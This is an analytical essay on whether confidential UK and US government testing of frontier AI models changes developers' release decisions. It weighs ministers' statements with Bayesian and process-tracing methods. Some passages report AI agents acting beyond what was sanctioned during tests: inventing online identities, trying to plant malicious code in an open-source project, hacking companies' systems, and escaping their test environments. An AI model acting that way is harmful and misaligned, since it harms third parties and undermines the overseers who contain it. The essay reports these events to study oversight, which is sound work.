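# Judging whether confidential government AI testing changes model releases

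## What government testers do, what they keep secret and who decides on release

Governments have begun to examine advanced AI models before the public can use them. A state body gets early access to a model, looks for dangerous abilities and weak points in its protections, and tells the developer what it found. The two main bodies doing this are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both work by agreement with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both keep most of their results confidential, and neither has the power, as a tester, to stop a launch. It is hard to tell from outside whether their work changes what developers release, when they release it or what protections they add, because the tests and the developers' reasons for acting on them or ignoring them are mostly not public.

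Britain set up UK AISI after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and it was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Its job is to gather evidence for the government on what "frontier" models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) can do and how they might cause harm. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models and that it works with companies to assess safeguards and suggest mitigations (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A safeguard here is any measure that limits harmful use of a model, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or account bans.

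CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and kept it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. According to the Department of Commerce announcement, its new tasks included looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI as partners. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, it had by then renegotiated the two older agreements and completed more than 40 evaluations,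 some on unreleased models.

Neither total measures influence, because a model released exactly as planned counts the same as one whose developer spent a month fixing it.

### One test, from access to launch

A test has roughly five stages: access, testing, the report to the developer, the developer's decision, and the launch. The public reliably sees only the launch. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the first four stages most fully, but it dates from before the institute changed its name, so some details may be out of date.

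Government testers first need access to the model, which the developer grants. UK AISI wants the version that customers will get and a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk to the company's technical staff about their internal results. CAISI has similar arrangements, and NIST notes that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these versions because when a model refuses a dangerous question, they can't tell whether it could have answered.

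Outsiders often cannot find out whether this stage took place. In January 2026, an MP who knew that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI Gemini 3 asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had also supplied their latest models. Narayan replied in a written answer, available on Parallel Parliament, that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested.

Then the testing itself. Time is short before a launch, so UK AISI designs its experiments in advance, down to the scoring rules and the draft form of the report. It described three tiers:

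- A light tier of automated tests takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- A standard tier adds manual work and new lines of attack on the safeguards, and takes one to two weeks.
- An elevated tier brings in full teams of experts, and sometimes studies of how much a model helps real people with a task. It can take several weeks.

A worrying result in one tier triggers testing in the next. The tests cover subjects including help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking, the ability to act for long periods without human direction, and the strength of the safeguards.

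This testing produces two kinds of result. A capability result describes what the model can do with its protections off, which helps determine how much protection it needs. A safeguard result describes how well the protections hold, and it can identify a particular weakness that the developer might fix before launch. The institute's own example of how testing improves safety involves safeguard results, with testers describing specific attacks and the developer strengthening the model against them.

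Some results become public. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that UK AISI ran 122 tests of hacking ability in July 2026 and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of the tests. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety classifiers for cyber misuse, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. Results like these provide information about the models but don't show what the companies did next.

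In the third stage, UK AISI reports specific findings to the developer, such as a weakness in a safeguard, and aims to do so before the developer releases the model. Outsiders do not see the exchange, and the developer may not see everything either. The institute withholds its full methods so that companies cannot tune a model to pass, and it said it was still working out how to disclose findings that touch on national security. Any finding withheld from the developer cannot have influenced the developer's decision about release.

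The developer then decides whether to launch as planned, delay, strengthen a safeguard, restrict who gets access, or drop a feature. It makes that decision in private, also considering its own test results and commercial deadlines. The public sees the launch and, usually, a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The card may include a paragraph or two on government testing.

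In July 2026, the question of how much can be concluded from those paragraphs came up in the Commons. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the Business and Trade Committee, complained that UK AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a shortened period. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, pointed to the companies' safety cards and offered the committee more detail, according to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Both may have been right, because testers can examine a model at length without getting to check the exact safeguards it ships with.

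### Why the findings stay confidential

Government testers keep details secret partly because publishing them could be dangerous. A precise account of how a safeguard fails comes close to instructions for defeating it, and a precise account of what a model knows about weapons is nearly as dangerous. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and experts from across government take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce.

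Some of the secrecy is also commercial, because the testers handle an unreleased product whose existence may itself be news. UK AISI gives each main company and each test its own code name, and restricts information to named lists of staff.

The UK's government testers also depend on developers' goodwill, because no British law obliges a developer to hand over a model. Narayan himself told the Business and Trade Committee that the UK's access was "very tenuous". A tester that embarrassed a company in public might not get the next model. That worry is plausible given the September 2026 reports, summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026), that both companies might keep new models back.

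The danger argument is a strong reason to hide the content of a finding, but a much weaker reason to hide that the finding existed or that the developer acted on it. Secrecy about those facts has to rest mainly on the commercial and diplomatic reasons. In practice, the secrecy extends further. The Business and Trade Committee asked in July 2026 to meet UK AISI and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date in the party-conference recess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told the institute's director that this was not how public bodies should work with Parliament.

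### What "no veto" means

Government testers advise developers, who decide whether to release their models. When Maynard suggested to the minister, Narayan, that Britain cannot stop these models from being released, Narayan agreed, saying, "We cannot stop those models". He added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either.

Narayan had given a longer answer in February to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, recorded in the uncorrected transcript *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked which British regulators could block an AI system before release if they saw serious risks. Narayan could name one clear case, the legal conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. He said that most other regulation checks compliance after release, and that UK AISI also works with developers before release.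 Chakrabarti contrasted this with medicines, which need approval before they can be sold.

The testers have no veto, but their governments have power over developers. Britain can punish a company for what its model does once it is in use, and ministers have taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the rules on illegal content, as Narayan told the Commons in Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). The US government made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, in a case that involved export controls on Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this case with the voluntary approach. A developer that listens to a tester may well have such powers in mind. The word "voluntary" can therefore mislead, because a company that is free to ignore the testers can still have good reason not to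 annoy the state that employs them.

Narayan defended the British arrangement in an interview with Paul Sandle of Reuters, published on 3 August 2026. Anthropic had just disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests, days after OpenAI revealed that one of its own agents had gone rogue. Narayan, newly promoted to the cabinet, said that UK AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, which no other country besides the US could claim. He said he cared about protecting the public, not about "obsessing only with the mechanism", and that the government would consider regulation if it came to look like the better route.

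He had made the argument behind this to MPs in July. To his knowledge, no country, at least outside the US, gets models before release because a statute requires it. Britain gets them because the institute has skills that the companies value. Anyone who wants to replace this arrangement with a legal duty has to show that the duty would produce better access, given that none of these companies trains its models in Britain or is legally based there.

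This argument is fairly persuasive about how Britain obtains models, but it does not address what happens after they arrive. A government could see every model early without altering a single release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, addressed that gap in July when it called for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene over harms, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). By the end of that month Narayan had shifted his emphasis towards resilience, saying that the risks had grown and that countries must build up their defences, as Stan reported in *Kanishka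 Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (2026).

### The American arrangements in 2026

The US system changed a good deal more during the year, and mostly in the direction of less public information.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, makes that designation after consulting other officials. Agencies also had to design, within the same 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days.

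The 30-day window ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which may be well before a general launch. The window can last at most 30 days and has no minimum length. The order also requires nondisclosure terms to protect the developer. Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the American testers also have no veto, and in their case the limit is written down.

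The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the parties the lead agencies must consult, and the benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service said coverage could have gaps if large developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors.

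*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the framework met its 1 August deadline. The White House did not publish it, and CBS News found that it was still unreleased on 10 September. Outsiders therefore know that a procedure exists and roughly what the order required of it, but not what the government promises to tell developers or what developers agree to do with that information.

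CAISI's public reports stopped at about the same time. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, citing the Wall Street Journal of 9 June. He asked them to let publication continue where possible. The CAISI reports that Budd singled out for praise were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so even before the halt there was little public record of what CAISI had told American companies. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency.

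The centre also lost two directors between April and July. The government fired the first within days of his hiring in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By October the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with Trump's order that the executive branch say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

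It has become unclear who the staff answer to. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited the two to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. That would fit with Budd's June letter, which he addressed to Kratsios and Cairncross, with the commerce secretary only copied in.

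*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, is the most recent account. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's staff now reported informally to the White House, which did not answer specific questions about the centre. According to the story, the centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the head of NIST was also its acting director. In September Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

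The evidence consists of anonymous sources and one unanswered inquiry, which is too little for a strong conclusion, although two separate news organisations describe the same drift. People who follow the centre disagree about what it would mean. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Either outcome would make the effect of a test harder to trace. If a developer delayed a model after CAISSI examined it, outsiders could not tell whether the cause was a technical finding or a call from the White House.

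## Stating the claim precisely and weighing evidence for it

The claim that government testing "made a difference" is too vague to be proven false. A testable claim about influence has to name an outcome, a cause and a baseline, which is what the developer would have done without the testing.

### Outcome, cause and baseline

Testing could alter five kinds of outcome, and outsiders can observe some of them much better than others.

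- The release date. Outsiders know when a model came out, but they rarely know when the developer had meant to release it.
- Who gets access. A developer might choose a staged release, which begins with a limited group of users and widens later, or keep a risky feature from some customers.
- A safeguard. The developer might retrain the model's refusals, tighten a safety classifier or watch accounts more closely.
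- A disclosure. The developer might describe a risk in the system card when it would otherwise have left it out.
- A cancelled launch. This would be the largest effect and the hardest to see, because a model that never appears leaves outsiders nothing to examine.

The cause of a change matters as much as the change itself. A finding has a date and some technical content. But a developer may also change a model before any finding exists, because it expects a test (the anticipation effect), or an official may ask for a delay, perhaps without having read the results. To justify its testing laboratory, a government has to show that the findings caused the change, because a minister can ask for a delay without a laboratory.

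Counterfactual influence is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done had the government not tested the model. The idea comes from philosophical theories of causation. In their simplest form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), "c caused e" means that if c had not occurred, e would not have occurred. Government evaluators usually estimate what would have happened without a policy from a group or period that the policy did not affect, which is how the UK government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* defines a counterfactual. Nobody can do that here, because there is no comparable case in which OpenAI launched the same model in the same week without showing it to the British government.

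This is an invented example of a testable claim: "UK AISI reported a weakness in the biology filter on 3 March. Because of that report, the developer rebuilt the filter before its launch on 20 March. It would otherwise have launched with the old one." The claim would be false if the developer had rebuilt the filter in February or launched with the old one. It would also be false if the developer had already planned the rebuild before the report arrived, even though the dates would fit.

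### When someone else would have found the flaw

A weakness report from UK AISI makes a released model safer only if the developer would not otherwise have fixed the weakness before launch. Suppose the institute reports a weakness and the developer fixes it three days later. The developer also has its own testers, may pay outside ones, and may have given the same model to CAISI. If any of them would have found the weakness before launch, the public would have received the same model either way, and the institute's counterfactual influence on that safeguard was zero.

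Philosophers call this problem preemption. In a standard example, two people throw stones at a bottle. The first stone causes the break, even though the second would have broken the bottle a moment later. According to the encyclopedia's current entry, doubts about preemption led the philosopher David Lewis to revise his counterfactual theory of causation, the best known such theory, fairly radically. An official can therefore truthfully say that a finding led to a fix even if the fix would have happened without it.

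Official evaluation standards do not fully close this gap. The UK government's *Magenta Book*, its central guidance on evaluating policies, describes methods for cases where nobody can measure the size of an effect. Many of these methods are meant to establish whether a policy contributed to a change, without attributing the whole change to it. That is reasonable for a jobs programme, whose results have many other influences. But a redundant finding could arguably meet the same standard, because it did contribute to the actual fix.

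The nearest measured rates for how often someone else would have found a flaw come from ordinary software. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, assembled more than 2,600 security flaws and counted how many at least two separate parties had disclosed. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android operating system. More than 60% of the repeat discoveries in those two products came within a month of the first disclosure. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other.

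The researchers had to correct the first version of their study because some apparent duplicates were automatic entries in Google's own bug database or repeat reports from the same person. Anyone counting duplicates in AI testing would face the same problem. If a developer's staff report finding a weakness a week after UK AISI described it to them, that doesn't show they would have found it alone.

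Repeat discovery seems to have become more common since then, because many people now search with the same AI tools. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs reported to Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. On the same mailing list, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, described different groups reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, told developers that if they had found a bug with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

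These are the impressions of a few maintainers, and a weakness in a model's safeguards differs from a bug in a file server. Still, they suggest that the baseline of what developers would find on their own is changing. The leading developers build the strongest of these tools and can use them on their own models, so a government finding that would have been new to them in 2024 may be one they would have made without help in 2026.

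The software figures may not settle how often government findings are redundant. They could overstate redundancy because government testers sometimes know things that a company does not. A finding that depends on classified knowledge of weapons is much less likely to be duplicated by others than a new way of phrasing a forbidden request. But the figures also miss some redundancy. Once the developer has repaired a flaw, nobody else can discover it in the repaired version, so counts of duplicates leave out the people who would have found it later, and the true rate of redundancy is higher than the counted one.

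When two government bodies test the same model, a claim that testing changed the model must specify whose testing it means. Suppose UK AISI and CAISI both report a weakness that the developer would have missed, and the developer fixes it. If either body had not tested the model, the other's report would still have led to the fix. Neither body made a difference individually, although together they changed the model. The claim "our institute made the difference" can therefore be false even when "government testing made the difference" is true.

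### Never, or only later

A developer that would have missed a flaw before launch might still have found it afterwards. People who evaluate economic policy treat getting the same result earlier as a separate kind of effect. What Works Growth's *Understanding additionality and deadweight* distinguishes it from getting more of a result, and uses "deadweight" for money spent on changes that would have happened anyway.

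If a model runs on the developer's own servers, fixing a weakness three weeks earlier spares the public three weeks of exposure. That may matter a great deal if the weakness concerns biological weapons, and very little if hardly anyone would have noticed it. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer cannot repair copies that people downloaded before the fix. Anyone who claims that testing "prevented" a weakness should say which of these situations they mean.

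### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how quickly the conditions add up. They are illustrations, and nobody has measured them. Take one finding that government testers report before a launch, and suppose that:

- the chance that the finding is new to the developer is 0.4;
- if it is new, the chance that the developer acts on it is 0.8;
- if the developer acts on it, the chance that everyone else would have missed the flaw before launch is 0.5.

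The chance that this finding produces a real change in the launched model is the product:

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16

The 0.4 removes flaws the developer already knew about, and the 0.5 removes those it would have found itself in the remaining time. An outsider who learned only that the developer had acted on the finding could not tell whether the finding was redundant in either of these ways.

Testers usually report more than one finding, so a 16% chance for each can make at least one real change likely. If ten findings each have that chance and their outcomes are independent, the probability that none of them matters is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 0.17. The chance of at least one real change is then about 83%. On these assumptions, a developer's claim that it would have fixed most of the reported problems anyway could be true, and so could the government's claim that its testing very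 probably improved the model.

The 83% depends heavily on the findings being independent, and they are not. They come from the same testers in the same two weeks, often through variations on one line of attack. A single universal jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards that works across a class of harmful requests, might account for several findings, and one fix might resolve them all. The developer's circumstances can also affect all the findings at once. A company with a thorough in-house team has probably found most of the flaws already, while a company racing a competitor may ignore the whole list.

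Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all developers are thorough, so each finding has a 2% chance of making a real change, and half are hurried but responsive, so each has a 30% chance. The average is still 16%. The chance of at least one real change from ten findings is now 18% with a thorough developer and 97% with a hurried one, or about 58% overall. If either all ten findings led to real changes or none did, it would be 16%. The expected number of real changes is 1.6 in every version. Dependence only concentrates the changes in fewer launches, so some get several improvements and others get none. This is one reason not to generalise from a single well-documented success.

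The third input, the chance that everyone else would have missed the flaw, also matters a good deal. If it is only one in five, each finding's chance of causing a real change drops to 0.064, and ten independent findings give a 48% chance of at least one real change. If developers would have caught four-fifths of the missed flaws soon after launch, the original 83% mostly reflects fixes that testing only made happen sooner. The chance that at least one of the ten findings led to a fix that would otherwise never have happened is only 28%.

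These figures include any real change, however small, such as a change to one filter. If one such change in twenty is serious enough to move the launch date or restrict who gets the model, each finding has a 0.8% chance of changing the release that much, and ten findings together have about an 8% chance. Whether the same round of testing has an 83% or an 8% chance of "making a difference" therefore depends on whether the speaker means a safeguard or a launch. Much of the disagreement about these institutes could come from two sides being right about different outcomes.

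### How far a statement should move belief

An outsider cannot look up any of those inputs. What reaches the public is mostly statements: a minister praises the institute, a company thanks it, an unnamed official says that a launch slipped. The standard tool for weighing them is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the testing had influence than if it had none. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to use it on single historical cases. The rule is that

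odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether the testing had influence, and a company then says that it "values its collaboration with government testers, which strengthened our safeguards". If the testing did have influence, the company would very likely say something like this, say with probability 0.9 (these probabilities are again invented). But it would probably say so even if the testing had no influence, with probability 0.7, because doing so is easy and pleases a government. The ratio is 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3, which raises the person's belief in influence from 50% to 56%.

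Now suppose the company says which safeguard failed, when the testers reported it, that its own tests had missed it and what it rebuilt before launch. Companies seldom publish this much detail, so the probability of such a statement might be only 0.3 even if the influence was real. If there was no influence, it might be 0.03, because the company would have to be mistaken or lying about something that several people could contradict. The ratio is 10, which raises belief to 91%. The detailed statement is the less likely of the two statements whether or not the influence was real, but this doesn't weaken it as evidence, because only the ratio between its two probabilities matters.

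Silence can be weighed in the same way. If the detailed statement never comes, belief falls only from 50% to 42%, because even real influence would usually go undescribed. Vague praise is nearly automatic, so its absence is more informative than its presence and should lower belief further, to 25%.

To estimate these probabilities, Fairfield and Charman recommend imagining, for each explanation, a world where it is true and asking how surprising the evidence would be there. For testimony, the evidence is that a particular source said something. Whether the statement is accurate depends on which explanation is right, so one cannot judge a minister's reliability before weighing what the minister said. A minister whose department funds the institute has a reason to credit the institute under either explanation.

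They also insist on comparing the claim with specific rival explanations, because "no influence" could be true in many different ways. Their main example is a 2005 Chilean reform that ended a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had publicly shamed the right-wing opposition into accepting it. Informants from the governing coalition said that the right had blocked the same change several times before. The pair judged this evidence about a thousand times more probable on Fairfield's account than if Chile's tradition of cross-party cooperation had produced the reform, because that tradition already existed when the right blocked the earlier attempts. They judged it only about twice as probable on Fairfield's account as if the right had accepted the reform because its wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

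When a company says, "The institute reported a weakness and we fixed it before launch," the statement is strong evidence that the company didn't ignore the report. It is almost no evidence against redundant discovery, because a company whose own staff would have found the flaw anyway could say the same thing. Suppose real influence, redundant discovery and an ignored report are equally likely at the start, and the probabilities of the company making this statement under them are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.01. The statement then raises the probability of real influence from 33% to 54% and of redundant discovery from 33% to 45%, while the probability of an ignored report falls to about 2%. It would have helped distinguish the first two explanations if the company had added that its own tests had missed the flaw.

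### Why repetition adds so little

Likelihood ratios multiply, which makes them easy to misuse. Two detailed statements with a ratio of 10 each would give a combined ratio of 100 and take an undecided reader to 99%, but only if the second statement would be as surprising as the first in a world where testing had no influence. A company that has told its story once will repeat it to a newspaper whether or not it is true. The second statement's ratio, given the first, is then close to 1, and the reader's belief should stay at the level it reached after the first statement, about 91%.

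The danger of counting repetitions as independent evidence is clearer with vague praise. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for ten repetitions of the weak compliment wrongly gives a combined ratio of about 12 and a belief of about 93%, higher than the one detailed account justified. A press office could exploit this error to make readers nearly certain by issuing the same sentence every month.

Statements from different speakers are not necessarily independent evidence. In the Chilean case, a finance ministry official and the former president gave similar accounts of why the opposition had yielded. Fairfield and Charman treated the two interviews as a single piece of evidence with a ratio of 10, because the two men's side would have discussed the matter and settled on a shared view. A minister and the director of an institute in the minister's department are in much the same position. Statements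 from a developer and a government that have agreed on the wording of an announcement are even less independent.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Before they used ratios, researchers who study single political events sorted evidence less mathematically. In process tracing, they examine one case for clues about what caused its outcome. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, judges a theory's predictions by their certainty and uniqueness. A prediction is certain to the extent that it must come true if the theory is right, and unique to the extent that no other theory makes it.

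A "hoop" test checks a prediction that is certain but not unique. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If not, the accused is innocent, but many innocent people were in the state too. For AI testing, one hoop test is whether the developer received the finding before settling the launch safeguards. If the finding arrived later, it cannot have shaped the launch, but an earlier arrival adds very little support for the claim that it did.

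A "smoking-gun" test checks a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost certainly guilty, but someone can be guilty without being seen with one. The equivalent here would be a dated internal message in which the developer's staff drop a settled launch plan and give the government's finding as their reason. Few outsiders will ever see such a message, so not having one is only weak evidence that the finding made no difference.

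Van Evera adds "doubly decisive" tests, which settle the matter whether the hypothesis passes or fails, like a bank camera that records the robbers' faces, and "straws in the wind", which are inconclusive by themselves. He says researchers usually have to work with straws in the wind. The table assigns invented probabilities to one example of each type of test, starting from even odds.

| Test | Evidence about a safeguard change | Probability if influence / if none | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
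|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The finding reached the developer before it settled the safeguards | 0.99 / 0.8 | 55% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | An internal message gives the finding as the reason for dropping the old plan | 0.1 / 0.001 | 99% | 47% |
| Doubly decisive | A complete decision log, open to inspectors, shows the finding changing the plan | 0.95 / 0.01 | 99% | 5% |
| Straw in the wind | The system card thanks the testers for their feedback | 0.5 / 0.35 | 59% | 43% |

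Secrecy mostly turns stronger tests into straw-in-the-wind tests, which provide only weak evidence. Van Evera describes a dispute over whether American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 to seize the Philippines. Their diaries and letters mention no conspiracy, which some historians take as proof that there was none. Others answer that good conspirators leave no records. The two sides disagree about how certainly the theory predicts a record, and the missing record cannot settle that. Anyone who claims that government testers have great influence in secret can make the same argument, and may even be right. But explaining why evidence is missing does not support the claim, and a claim that fits every possible record cannot be tested.

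The labels depend on what the researcher already believes. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) discusses a Sherlock Holmes story in which a victim is found with an odd knife. The knife is a smoking gun to a reader who thinks nobody would carry it innocently, and a straw in the wind to anyone else. Fairfield and Charman would drop the labels because evidence differs in degree, and the ratio already expresses the degree. The table supports their argument, since both tests that can defeat the claim do so through the same arithmetic. The labels are still useful because they need no numbers and prompt people to ask what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

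### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

Every probability in these examples is made up, and in real cases they would be little better than guesses, which is a serious problem. Zaks (2020) reviewed the literature in *Updating Bayesian(s)* and concluded that the method in its current state "introduces more bias than it corrects for". Someone who already believes in the institutes can choose 0.03 where a sceptic would choose 0.15, and the formula will then restate their existing belief as a percentage.

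Fairfield and Charman, who defend the method, accept that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning an interview into a probability, and that numbers may hide vagueness behind "false precision". Giving a range only moves the arbitrariness to the ends of the range. Their appendix working through the Chilean case in full was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. They add that a day or two of intensive teaching is not enough to learn the technique.

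They reply that people who weigh evidence without numbers make the same guesses without stating them. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) answered Zaks directly in *Understanding Bayesianism* and took a much more positive view of what the approach can do. Numbers show where two readers disagree. Suppose the believer and the sceptic agree that a detailed statement has a probability of 0.3 if the influence was real. If it was not, the believer puts the probability at 0.03 and the sceptic at 0.15, so the believer ends up 91% confident that the influence was real and the sceptic 67%. They now know that they disagree only about how often a company would give a government credit it had not earned, and they can look for examples.

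An analyst can also vary the guesses to see which conclusions hold. If the chance of a detailed statement without influence is anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, belief ends up between 97% and 75%. For the vague statement, even a generous cut in its probability without influence, from 0.7 to 0.5, gives only 64%. So the ranking of the two statements holds across these guesses, although the percentages change. The percentages also depend on the reader's starting belief. A reader who begins with a 10% belief in influence should end at 53% after the detailed statement and at about 12% after the vague one. For that reason, Fairfield and Charman suggest that an analyst may report only the ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds.

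They convert ratios into decibels, the unit used for loudness, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. They suggest treating about 30 decibels as decisive. The invented detailed statement scores 10, well short of that. The vague one scores about 1, which the statistician I. J. Good regarded as the smallest difference in belief that people can reliably judge.

On balance, the reply justifies using the method to rank evidence and find the source of a disagreement, but not to claim that a government test had a 91% chance of changing a launch. The method is also weakest when the evidence is only moderately strong and conflicts, because small changes in the guesses can then reverse the answer, and those are the cases where people most want to use it.

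Analysts should write down their probabilities before reading the evidence, which helps reduce the worst of the bias that comes from choosing them afterwards. The *Magenta Book* asks government evaluators to time-stamp their plans before they begin, and describes a method called contribution tracing, in which everyone involved first agrees on what would prove or disprove the claim. An outsider can do a small version of this for the next big model by writing down, before the system card comes out, which sentence in it would count as strong evidence of influence, which would count as politeness, and how much the lack of either should lower their belief in the claim.

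## Weighing what ministers and officials say

British ministers have told Parliament that government testing changes AI models before release. American officials have said much less about their own testing. Most of the British claims come from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

The two strongest statements are written answers to MPs, both available on Parallel Parliament. On 27 March 2026, Narayan wrote that tests by UK AISI had turned up "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" which developers, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, "have addressed prior to release". On 28 April he went further, writing that "AISI's findings lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment" and that this reduced the risk "from day one".

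Neither MP had asked whether testing changed anything. One asked in March how the institute hears of AI incidents in critical infrastructure, and the other asked in April about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan volunteered the claim both times. In April it also served as an argument against a legal requirement, because there is less need for one if a voluntary system already produces changes.

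His other statements are weaker. In October 2025 he told MPs that the institute had tested over 30 models and that their abilities were rising, but he mentioned no changes, according to Parallel Parliament. In an answer of 5 March 2026, also on Parallel Parliament, he said the government had "improved AI model security". By 10 June he was saying that the institute works "hand in hand with developers" to strengthen protections (UK Parliament, 2026).

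The figure of "over 30" models appears in both the October and the April answers. The institute presumably tested some models in those six months, and "over 30" would still be true if the total had reached 45. Officials probably reused a stock paragraph, since civil servants normally draft these answers for a minister to approve. Several answers built from the same paragraph should count as one piece of evidence.

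In a written statement of 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) gave details of incidents and spending but no results from UK AISI's work on models before release. He described how AI agents had escaped their test environments over the summer, and listed spending of £115 million, £210 million and £90 million on defences. He also said that UK AISI had stopped the relevant work after its own incident and published the results of its investigation. On models before release, he said only that the institute was set up to work with developers to strengthen those models.

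### Two readings of "addressed prior to release"

On a generous reading, the March answer means that UK AISI found weaknesses OpenAI and Anthropic had missed, and that the companies fixed them because the institute reported them. The sentence would also be true if the companies already knew about many of these weaknesses, or would have found them in time, and fixed them as part of normal launch preparation. It contains no information about what the developers knew before the institute's report arrived, and no claim that the report led to the fixes.

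Narayan wrote of a large number of weaknesses "that labs have addressed", which also leaves open how many they did not address. That number could be large too. "Addressed" might mean that a company fully repaired a weakness, partly repaired it, or decided to watch accounts more closely.

Narayan could have written the same sentence whether the testing led to a few of the repairs or all of them. Suppose the institute reports 50 weaknesses and the developer repairs 40 before launch. If the developer had already listed 25 of those 40 and would have found another 12 before launch without the institute, the testing accounts for three repairs. If it had listed none and would have found none, the testing accounts for all 40.

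"A large number" is also hard to interpret because it depends on what testers count. According to the June answer, the institute's study of AI agents identified "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" across finance, healthcare and other sectors. If testers count each successful attack as a vulnerability, a few underlying flaws can produce a large number.

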